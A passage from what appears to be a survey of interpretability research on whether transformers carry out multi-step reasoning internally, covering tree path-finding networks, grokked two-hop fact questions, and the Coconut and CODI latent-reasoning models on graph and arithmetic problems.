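*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses alignment search to compare algorithms that the language model Llama might use for arithmetic on cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. It concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. If so, when asked which month is four months after October, the model should compute 14 before converting it to February. A test for this step has to distinguish a vector that represents 14 from one that only stores 10 and 4, just as the second rotation distinguished a relation between two words from the words themselves.

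## Small transformers trained on deduction and path-finding

The Neural Unifier had one designated place for the reduced query, but its accuracy figures suggest that the query wasn't there. An ordinary transformer has no such place, but if it is small and trained on a single task, researchers can check every layer and position for the steps the task requires. In one such network, they found backward chaining of the kind Picco and colleagues had hoped for.

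### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths through trees with 16 numbered nodes. Each prompt lists the edges of a tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network, which has six layers with one attention head each, then writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are far too many possible trees for memorisation to explain this accuracy.

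Take a smaller tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 5→7, where the root is 1 and the goal is 7. The network first has to choose between 2 and 3, and it can't tell which is right without looking several edges ahead. It avoids the choice by starting at the goal, since every node has only one parent:

| Layer | Added at the final position | How the network finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Copies the goal |
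| 2 | 5 | Finds the edge that ends in 7 |
| 3 | 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 5 |
| 4 | 1 | Finds the edge that ends in 2 |

The network predicts what comes next at the final position, which is the last token of the prompt. That position now holds the whole path, so the network outputs 2 and runs again with 2 as the current node. An edge from 5 to 7 works like the rule that rough people are green, so moving from 7 back to 5 is the same kind of step as reducing "Bob is green" to "Bob is rough".

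Layer 1 also copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of the 7 in 5→7 holds both numbers. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every true case and gives no false positives. A probe for the whole edge, applied at the position of the edge's end, scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. The low score before layer 1 makes it unlikely that the probe itself computes the edges.

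They tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that exchanges vectors which should mean the same thing. If layer 3 contributes only the information that 2 is two edges above the goal, its output can come from any other tree where this is true, however different the rest of that tree is. The score is:

(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (normal loss − random loss)

The random loss is the loss of a network that scores every token equally, so 100% means the exchange did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100%. A head that the network ignored would also score 100%, but the network can't be ignoring all its heads, because only attention can carry information about the edges to the final position.

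### Partial paths in spare positions

The network has six layers, so it can climb at most five edges from the goal, but some paths are longer. It therefore also climbs from other nodes and stores the results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the final position holds a climb from the goal to node 8, and a register token holds a climb from node 8 to node 3, the network can join them to reach node 3.

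The network processes its input from left to right, and the goal comes after the edges, so it makes these partial climbs before it processes the goal. A climb's starting node depends largely on the register token's position. The climb at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6. Many of the stored paths must therefore be useless for the given question, so someone who decoded one could not assume it was part of the solution.

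A linear probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers had used the network's attention to work out which path to expect at each token, so the result mainly confirms that the vectors contain what the heads appeared to copy. Patching gives better evidence that the network uses these vectors. Replacing the register tokens' vectors with those from another tree had no effect for paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect for five, and a significant effect for longer paths, which need the extra climbs.

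Even on long paths, the network supplements these climbs with a guess. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This guess is sensible when the goal is far away, because a child without children is then a dead end. Some correct answers on long paths may therefore rest partly on this guess rather than on a complete chain of steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that trees largely remove the need for search, since there is at most one path between any two nodes. The tree-climbing network never has to turn back, unlike a solver of Bob's puzzle, who has to after trying "smart". Brinkmann and colleagues also restricted their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they had trained the network on shuffled lists.

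Theoretical work suggests that layers and written steps can partly replace each other. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single layer can learn path-finding in trees if the network writes out its steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parity, which is whether a list contains an odd number of ones. If training removes the written steps in stages, each layer learns to compute one level of the tree of partial results.

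### Which statements did the network use?

A full account of a proof also has to name the facts and rules behind each conclusion. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to recover these from attention with a method called MechanisticProbe. It records how strongly the end of the prompt attends to each statement in each layer. From these numbers, one classifier predicts whether a statement belongs to the proof, and another predicts its height in the proof tree. Both simply copy the labels of the most similar examples they have seen. Their scores are relative to a network with random weights:

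score = (F1 − F1 for random weights) / (1 − F1 for random weights)

F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give 0.8, or 80%.

Hou and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 on the task of finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, for k from 1 to 8. They also applied it to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on puzzles from the ProofWriter dataset and on school science questions. They either put four solved examples in LLaMA's prompt or trained it further on the puzzles (fine-tuning).

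| Network and task | Correct answers (%) | Finding used statements (%) | Ordering them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before fine-tuning | 0 | 6 to 26 | under 1 to 21 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 91 to 99.6 | 77 to 94 | 88 to 98 |
| LLaMA, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned, 4 statements | 100 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned, 24 statements | 100 | 17.3 | 94.4 |
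| LLaMA, science questions (depth 1) | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |

When given 24 statements, the fine-tuned LLaMA answered everything correctly, but its attention gave little indication of which statements it had used. It may have first combined the statements at other positions, as the tree-climbing network does, making attention to them from the end of the prompt unnecessary.

The ordering scores look much better, but the ProofWriter puzzles in this test need at most one rule. Ordering the statements then only requires telling the fact from the rule, which might be possible from their wording alone. One-rule proofs also have no intermediate conclusion to find.

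Across random samples of 64 to 128 puzzles, LLaMA's accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the ordering score, but only at 0.27 with the score for finding statements. Difficulty may explain part of the correlation with ordering, since accuracy and ordering scores are both lower for puzzles with many statements. Hou and colleagues also negated one irrelevant statement in each puzzle. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the ordering score was below 0.7, and rose by around 4% where it was high.

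To test whether GPT-2 uses this information, they removed some of its attention heads. Accuracy dropped significantly without the 10% of heads most selective for a number's size, but changed little without the 40% most selective for a number's place in the list. The size-selective heads clearly matter, but this doesn't establish that GPT-2 follows the steps of the tree. LLaMA was not tested this way.

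MechanisticProbe reads attention weights, not the vectors that attention produces. The weights indicate where information came from, but not what the network computed from it. A network could attend to both "Bob is big" and "big people are rough" without representing the conclusion "Bob is rough".

### Decodable long before it is used

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* follows a single intermediate conclusion through training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts, which they illustrate with two real ones: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. The network also trained on two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born, and then had to answer new ones without writing the intermediate answer, in this case "Michelle". The two-step training questions used 95% of the facts (the *practised* facts) and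 left out the other 5% (the *isolated* facts), which the network saw only individually.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but until then it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new questions about practised facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the penalty on large weights during training, which favours solutions that store less. With 7.2 two-step training questions for each practised fact, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items, while working in two steps requires at most two copies of the 40,000 facts.

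When grokking began, projecting the layer 5 vector at the word "wife" onto the vocabulary already revealed "Michelle" strongly. Replacing this vector with one from a run that had another relation in place of "wife" rarely changed the answer at the start of grokking, but changed it much more often by the end. The network therefore came to use the intermediate conclusion only gradually, although it was decodable from the start of grokking.

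Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, made the test more specific. Adapted to this example, they would take the vector for "Barack's wife" from the question about her birth year and insert it into a question about where Alan's boss lives. If the vector stands for Michelle, the network should now say where Michelle lives, which answers neither of the original questions. They compared the results with how often vocabulary projection recovered the right intermediate conclusion:

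| Stage of training | New questions the network can answer | Decoded, practised first fact | Decoded, isolated first fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Hardly any | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| First generalisation | Both facts practised | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Further generalisation | Also isolated first fact | 99.9% | 99.8% |

During memorisation, the swap almost never worked, even though decoding succeeded 92.1% of the time for practised facts.

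Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the set-up. The network reads from left to right, so its vector at "wife" is the same whether or not "born in" follows. Training also includes the shorter question of who Barack's wife is, which the network must answer with "Michelle" at that same position. Decoding the name there shows that the network can answer the shorter question, but not that it will use the answer in the longer one.

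As the network learned to generalise, its vectors for the same person became more alike across questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether such vectors are interchangeable. In the example, this would mean replacing the vector for "Barack's wife" with the one for "Malia's mother" and checking whether the answer is still 1964. Such swaps mostly failed early in training and succeeded more often as accuracy on new questions rose. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network does rely on it. They also replaced the vector at "born in" with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure that 1964 wasn't already stored there.

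The similarity and the swaps together are good evidence that the vector represents Michelle herself and that the network uses it. The swaps alone don't show that it represents Michelle, because a vector that stored only the words "Malia" and "mother" could also pass that test if later layers looked up both facts. But storing only those words would not explain why the vectors for Michelle become similar whichever words lead to her.

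In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues found a similar delay in transformers that share weights between layers. One network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to produce the right intermediate conclusions for questions about isolated facts, but its use of these conclusions stabilised only after a million steps.

### A right step and a wrong answer

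Wang and colleagues found that their network never learned to answer two-step questions about isolated facts, even after 2 million training steps. It still produced the right intermediate conclusion in layer 5 but did not combine it with the second fact. In this case, reading the intermediate step helps locate the error.

The network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Wang and colleagues argue that the network doesn't learn to store an isolated fact in its upper layers, because training never requires the fact there. Zhang and colleagues add that when the network answers a plain question about Michelle's birth year, the answer is already present by layer 5. The upper layers only convert it into output, so they aren't trained to look it up. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, don't cause this problem. The network retrieves both ages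 in its lower layers at the same time, and it can compare people whose ages it learned only as isolated facts.

Both teams got models to use isolated facts in two-step questions by sharing weights between the lower and upper layers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) achieved the same in a standard transformer by changing only the training data. They presented every fact a second time with a placeholder token that moved it to the position where the second lookup takes place. This worked only if the practised facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included two-step questions.

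*Feature Resemblance* (2026) describes the underlying problem mathematically. A network that has learned to get from A to B and from B to C can't combine the two steps if the vector it produces for B differs from the one it expects as input. In the paper's simplified setting, two-step reasoning becomes possible if training includes examples that map B to itself, but not otherwise. Venuto and Venuto tried a more complex task with no two-step questions in training, and adding such examples did not help.

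Venuto and Venuto measured success by accuracy, which doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. He et al. trained one network with extra two-step questions in which the isolated facts always came second. Its accuracy on new questions rose late, as in grokking, but the right intermediate conclusion could not be decoded from its middle layers by vocabulary projection. The conclusion may have been there in a form that this method can't decode. However, the network had probably learned another way to reach the answer, because it also failed to combine newly learned facts with old ones. Networks with a decodable intermediate conclusion could often do so if the new fact came first.

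### From small networks to larger ones

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to perform inference steps in its vectors, and that researchers can sometimes identify both the steps and how the network uses them. The evidence is weaker for puzzles like Bob's. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained networks on facts and rules with up to three conditions. In their original data, the number of times the query appeared in a puzzle correlated with the answer (0.43). They reduced this correlation to 0.08 by adding nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, which makes a shortcut like the one suspected in the Neural Unifier less useful.

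Vompa and Tammet's networks learned to answer both directly and with written steps. In networks with up to 128 layers, direct answers became about as reliable as written reasoning for proofs of up to six steps. As the number of layers grew, a linear probe also got better at identifying which intermediate statements were provable. This suggests forward chaining, but Vompa and Tammet did not test whether the networks use the decoded information. The obstacles they mention include the problem with flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues described and the possibility that a network learns more than one algorithm.

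Networks may also organise a problem differently than a person would. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to Sudoku puzzles. The model represents the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell. In its last layer, individual neurons detect when only one digit remains possible for a cell. A researcher looking only for a cell-by-cell representation could have missed much of this structure.

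Steps are unusually easy to find in small tasks because most entities have a single token and the intermediate conclusion forms at a known position. Brinkmann and colleagues also gave each node one token for the start of an edge and another for the end. When Wang and colleagues used two-token names instead, generalisation took longer, and the second token of the intermediate name became easier to decode only as grokking progressed. Facts in ordinary text come in many wordings and positions, so the distinction between practised and isolated facts may be less clear in a large model.

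*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the tree-climbing network's mechanism with one that other researchers have proposed for large language models, in which the middle layers work with abstract variables rather than particular words. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that large models climb from a goal one step per layer. Venuto and Venuto expect the mechanisms in larger models to be more spread out and their stages harder to separate. If so, swapping one vector at one position may not be enough to test for an intermediate conclusion.

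## Coconut on graph questions and the claim of parallel search

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can take in one pass. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a latent reasoning model from Meta, makes extra passes before it answers. Each pass produces one vector, called a latent thought, which is a natural candidate for an inference step. Coconut's inventors argued that a single latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once. If so, a probe for one intermediate conclusion would miss much of what the vector contains.

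### Feeding a vector back in

A language model normally turns its last vector into a word and uses that word's embedding as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out the word. Once the model has read the question, its last vector becomes the next input directly. With two latent thoughts, the inputs are:

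e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), h₁, h₂

Here e(x) is the embedding of a token, h₁ is the model's last vector after it reads the question, and h₂ is its last vector after it also receives h₁. A special marker then switches the model back to words. In principle, h₁ could carry forward several alternatives that choosing a word would discard.

Training starts with written solutions. In stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. By the last stage, only the answer is left in words. For a question x with steps s₁ to s_M, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at stage k as:

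−log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x)

The paper describes this as compressing the removed steps into hₖ. But Hao and colleagues point out that the loss rewards a thought only for helping to predict what comes next, so the thought need not contain the step it replaced. The model can even ignore hₖ if it can predict the rest from x.

### Two sets of graph questions

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, on two datasets about imaginary categories. A question from the first, PrOntoQA, gives rules such as "Zumpuses are gorpuses" and asks whether the statement "Stella is not floral" is true. Stella is a zumpus, and the rules lead from zumpus through gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus to floral, so the statement is false.

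Hao and colleagues created the second dataset, ProsQA, to require more search. One question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. These are some of its rules, with an arrow for "is a":

- Tom → terpus, dumpus
- terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus
- brimpus → lempus

The right path is Tom, terpus, brimpus, lempus. A model that writes out its steps has to choose one of four categories after "terpus", and some choices lead to dead ends. On another question, the model trained on written steps reached a dead end and invented a rule to continue. On average, a ProsQA question has 23 people and categories, 36 links between them, and a shortest path of 3.8 links.

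### The evidence for parallel search

Breadth-first search avoids this choice by following all the links at once. From Tom, it would first reach terpus and dumpus, then fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, and so on until it found one of the two possible answers.

Hao and colleagues tested whether Coconut does something similar by switching it back to words early and recording the probability of each category it might write next. In a question about Alex, who belongs to four categories, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach from another of the four categories but not from "lempus", so the first thought had apparently not committed it to "lempus". Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second. They also separated right from wrong categories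 more clearly near the ends of paths, which would explain why delaying the choice helps.

These probabilities describe what the model would write, which may differ from what the thought contains. The model can still attend to the question while writing and could compute the candidates then. Uncertainty about the next word would also spread the probability over several words.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise theory. As summarised in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), the i-th thought is the average of the embeddings of everything reachable in i steps. In the Tom example, the second thought would therefore include the embeddings of fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. If all the category embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the average of n of them has a dot product of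 1/n with each of those n and 0 with any other. The next pass could then follow the links from all n categories at once.

This theory makes a testable claim about the vector's structure. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on a modified ProsQA, and its thoughts did have higher dot products with reachable categories than with unreachable ones. The first Coconut model, however, started from a GPT-2 already trained to predict ordinary text.

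### Right answers without latent thoughts

Hao and colleagues' own results gave some reason to doubt that GPT-2 was searching in this way:

| Training of GPT-2 | PrOntoQA, % correct | ProsQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged curriculum, no thoughts | 99.9 | 95.5 |
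| Staged curriculum, fixed tokens instead of thoughts | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut did far better on ProsQA than a model that writes out its steps. A model trained with the same curriculum but without latent thoughts also did far better, while Coconut trained without the curriculum did no better than a model that answers directly.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut to use six latent thoughts, then made it answer after fewer. On every ProsQA test question, the GPT-2 version gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six, and on PrOntoQA it almost always did. Models that write their steps needed, on average, 98% of them on ProsQA and 47% on PrOntoQA before their answer stopped changing. In another test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent thought with the average thought at its position, which contains nothing specific to the question. Coconut's accuracy did not change on either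 dataset.

In their replication, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA and a direct-answer model scored 76.0%, but the direct-answer model had not been trained on written solutions. They therefore trained a single model on the same data to answer in three ways. It scored 94.2% when answering directly, 94.2% with latent thoughts and 88.2% with written steps. A version based on the larger Llama 3.2 1B scored 99.8%, 99.8% and 98.4%, respectively. Training on written solutions evidently improves the model, but the model doesn't need latent thoughts to use what it has learned.

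Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used vocabulary projection to compare Coconut with a GPT-2 that writes its steps. In the GPT-2 that writes its steps, the correct next category had the highest probability early on and the final answer overtook it only at the end, whereas in Coconut the final answer had the highest probability from the start. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought. This is plausible for a 12-layer model, since the tree-climbing network described earlier could follow five links in six layers. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point in four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

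Dilgren and Wiegreffe think that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' probabilities was also the final answer. That seems unlikely, because those candidates were only one or two links from the start, and ProsQA answers are at least three links away. One experiment had the model continue a written solution and the other had it give its current best guess, and the model may be able to do both.

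PrOntoQA is weaker evidence of search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that all its questions can be solved by always moving to the category with the most links to further categories. Stella is both a brimpus and a zumpus, but brimpus leads to one further category and zumpus to two, so the rule picks zumpus. Applying the rule at each step gives the whole path to "floral". A model could approximate the rule by counting how often the question mentions each category, though nobody has shown that Coconut does this.

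### The same pattern without feedback

Aswal and colleagues repeated the test for parallel search on a matched control model. It was trained with Coconut's curriculum, but in place of thoughts it received learned vectors that are the same for every question, so it could not pass the result of one search step back in as the next input. The table shows the GPT-2 results. A spread of 0 means that one candidate has all of the candidates' combined probability, and a spread of 1 means that this probability is divided equally among them.

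| Thoughts before switching to words | Spread, Coconut | Spread, control | Top candidate correct, Coconut (%) | Top candidate correct, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 92.9 | 97.3 |

The supposed sign of breadth-first search, early uncertainty that gives way to the right path, appears just as clearly without feedback. That uncertainty may also mean little. After one thought, the candidates' combined probability was less than half a percent in both models, so neither model was likely to write any of them.

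Aswal and colleagues also trained a Coconut model that kept the feedback but drew 30% of its training from other stages of the curriculum. This change reversed the trend, and the model's top candidate was correct 90.7% of the time after one thought but 70.9% after four. The same change did not reverse the trend in Llama 3.2 1B. The control may still be searching within its layers, but the pattern is not evidence for the particular mechanism that Hao and colleagues proposed.

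### Influence by degrees

When Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent thoughts from Coconut, its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, a difference of one question in 500. They then ran the model on a question with a different answer and patched in the thoughts from the original question. This did not move the output towards the original answer, but patching in the vectors at the question's token positions did.

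Patching is a demanding test because the inserted thoughts are paired with the wrong set of rules. A model that normally combines its thoughts with the question might therefore fail it. Still, if the last thoughts contained the result of a completed search, one would expect at least some recovery.

Aswal and colleagues calculated which directions of small change in each thought affect the loss most. In Coconut, about 12 directions in the 768-dimensional vector captured 95% of this sensitivity. Removing these directions left accuracy intact, but multiplying the thought's component along them by a large factor changed many answers. Amplifying random directions had significantly less effect.

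The sensitive directions contained only 2.6% of the vector's length, while 12 random directions would typically contain about √(12/768), or 12.5%. Amplifying the random directions therefore moved the vector farther but changed fewer answers, so the distance moved cannot alone explain the difference.

Aswal and colleagues call the influence of latent thoughts graded because the later computation responds to them if the signal is strong enough, even though removal alone would suggest that Coconut bypasses them. Other results fit this view. When they patched only the output of attention, the thoughts had a small but measurable effect, and removing the thoughts from the model with the mixed curriculum lowered its score by 4.2 points. On arithmetic, removal lowered Coconut's score far more.

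But a network can be sensitive to a direction without relying on it. Aswal and colleagues chose these directions because changing them affects the loss, and at a factor of 100 the amplified part alone would be 2.6 times as long as the original vector. Such vectors may never occur in normal use, as they acknowledge. They also did not identify what the directions represent, so the answers could change for reasons that don't involve candidate paths.

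Their caution about removal is still justified, because a model may use its thoughts when they are present and another route when they are missing, as with the backup attention heads described earlier. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise accept that Coconut might search when nobody stops it early. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests, Coconut got 17 of 500 questions right with its thoughts and wrong without them, so the thoughts may matter for a few questions even in the GPT-2 version.

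### Models trained from scratch

The best evidence for parallel search comes from models that have never learned ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Vocabulary projection showed the correct next category in the lead, with considerable probability left for its neighbours. Removing the thoughts was much more damaging than in the fine-tuned models:

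| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts, % correct | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Without thoughts, % correct | 13.8 | 16.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

Some of the drop may come from the training format. These models learned to name the i-th category on the path after i thoughts, so a model without thoughts may name a category near the start instead of the answer.

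Depth also seems to matter more than the table suggests. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, the gap shrank substantially at 8 and 12 layers. Vocabulary projection on the deeper models showed the answer early, without the intermediate categories. Among models with about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a narrow 12-layer model scored 72.4% and 70.0%. A model with enough layers can apparently do much of the computation before its first thought. Width may help because a longer vector has more room to keep several candidates apart.

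Pretraining may also hinder parallel search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave language models weighted averages of word embeddings as input and found that the models soon treated each average much like its most likely word. In Pythia-1B, the tendency to settle on one word in the final layers grew gradually during pretraining. But learning to predict the next token can't be the only cause, because a small model trained from scratch on written solutions and then with Coconut still kept several candidates.

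The theory is therefore a credible account of some shallow models, and it shows what latent thoughts could do in others. Researchers still need to test whether a model uses the alternatives in its thoughts or only the leading candidate. Removing a whole thought removes both, but one could edit a single candidate instead. Adding the embedding of "rorpus", which leads to "scrompus", to Tom's second thought should make the wrong answer more likely. Subtracting "brimpus" should make "lempus" less likely, while subtracting the dead end "lorpus" should make little difference.

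## Coconut and CODI on arithmetic word problems

Coconut's latent thoughts made almost no difference to its answers on graph questions, but they matter in arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested four latent reasoning models on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. When they replaced each thought with the average thought at its position, accuracy fell by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points, so the thoughts must contain problem-specific information that helps the model answer. Arithmetic also suits vocabulary projection, because the intermediate results are numbers and most small numbers are single tokens.

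### A teacher and a student in one network

Two of the four models were versions of Coconut. The other two were versions of CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, designed because they suspected that Coconut forgets too much as training removes its written steps. In CODI, too, the model's last vector becomes its next input. But CODI learns to solve each problem in two ways at the same time. As a teacher, the network learns to write the steps and then the answer. As a student, the same network produces six latent thoughts and then only the answer. In both roles the answer begins with "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's vectors at the colon towards the teacher's:

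loss = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_match

The first two terms penalise wrong text predictions in each role. L_match is the difference between the teacher's and student's vectors at the colon, averaged over the model's layers. It adjusts only the student's vectors, so the teacher's do not drift towards the student's, which contain less information.

At the colon, the teacher has processed the written steps but has not yet given the answer, so its vectors there should reflect the steps. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could copy the answer from it. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7% when they included that step, and to 24.5% when they instead dropped the matching term.

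On arithmetic word problems, CODI scored 43.7% with GPT-2, close to the 44.1% of a GPT-2 that writes out its steps. Coconut scored 34.1%, and a GPT-2 that answers directly scored 19.1%. With Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps and 30.9% for direct answers.

This loss does not assign particular steps to particular thoughts. The student only has to produce the right vectors at the colon and the right answer, and it could do so with thoughts that nobody can read.

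### Intermediate results in the thoughts

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, 6 times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday to Wednesday. The task is to find how far he walked on Wednesday. The steps are 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. Vocabulary projection decodes CODI's six thoughts and the vector that follows them as 24, punctuation, 28, punctuation, 28, punctuation and 28. The model then answers 13.

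Shen and colleagues took the problems that CODI had answered correctly and looked for the intermediate results among each thought's five most probable tokens. They found matches for 97.1% of the problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% of those with two and 75.0% of those with three. They did not report the match rate for problems that CODI answered incorrectly.

They also trained a GPT-2 to write only these decoded results, such as "24, 28", before its answer. It scored 34.0%, nearly ten points below CODI. CODI's thoughts may therefore contain more information than the decoded numbers, although the difference in training could also explain part of the gap.

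CODI's thoughts seem to alternate between two roles. Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Scratchpad Thinking*, describe even-numbered thoughts as storing numbers and odd-numbered ones as performing operations on them. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, studied the Llama version on three-step problems and found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth thoughts. A probe in *latent reasoning sprint 2*, a follow-up on the same model, also responded most strongly at these two positions. But the follow-up also detected the final answer in the second and fourth thoughts, which is unexpected if those thoughts only store numbers.

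The evidence for fixed roles comes partly from attention. The forum post *TL;DR reproducing CODI attention map interpretability results with a dashboard* points out that *Scratchpad Thinking* averages attention over all heads and layers, which can hide heads that do something else. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find the alternation in Coconut and found no clear alternating pattern in the Llama version of CODI. The alternation is probably specific to particular trained models rather than a general feature of latent reasoning.

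### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wanted to know how often the thoughts contain a whole solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference trace for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answers correctly, and its vectors look almost like a worked solution:

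| Vector | Numbers from the solution among its top three tokens |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3, 10 |
| Thought 2 | 30 |
| Thought 3 | None |
| Thought 4 | 5, 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 |
| Thought 6 | 30 |
| Next vector | 70 |

Their first algorithm searches for such a trace by working backwards through the ten most probable tokens of each vector. For Carmen's problem, it checks that 70 is among the candidates for the answer, then looks for 30 and 40 in the thoughts. It also looks for 10 and 3 somewhere before 30, and 5 and 8 somewhere before 40. An easier version of the search treats the numbers in the question as already available, so only the intermediate results have to appear. Many problems have several valid solutions, and the algorithm accepts any on its list.

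For Coconut with GPT-2, the search succeeded on 93% of correct answers in the easier version and 65% when every number had to appear in the thoughts. For the other three models, the rate fell from between 65% and 71% to between 8% and 17%. Most of the models apparently take the original numbers directly from the question and use the thoughts for results.

As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's thoughts for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. They found a correct trace for 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong.

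Both comparisons are less informative than they look. The search first looks for a trace's final result among the candidates for the answer. A trace from another problem will usually end in a different number, so the search would usually fail whatever the thoughts contain. A harder test would use wrong traces that reach the right answer with numbers from the question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 80 − 10 = 70.

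The same limit applies when the models answer wrongly. The correct answer was among the top ten candidates in only 46.5% to 56.0% of these cases, so the search could not succeed in the rest. When the correct answer was among the candidates, the search found a full trace at least 43% of the time (24/56). The models' thoughts may therefore differ less between right and wrong answers than the headline figures suggest.

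In one problem the model gets wrong, Bailey starts with an unknown amount of money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The second thought correctly decodes to 40, which the model should subtract from 100 to get 60. It answers 140 instead, and 60 ranks several places lower among the candidates. The decoded 40 suggests that the model multiplied correctly and made its mistake afterwards.

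The search is less successful on problems with more steps. For Coconut with GPT-2, it found a trace for 99% of correct answers to two-step problems but only 38% of those to five-step problems. For CODI with GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. Some of these failures occur because the search's list of solutions is incomplete. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut's thoughts contain 36 and 46 but not 76, probably because the model adds all three numbers at once. This solution is valid but was not on the list.

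### Building a solution without knowing it

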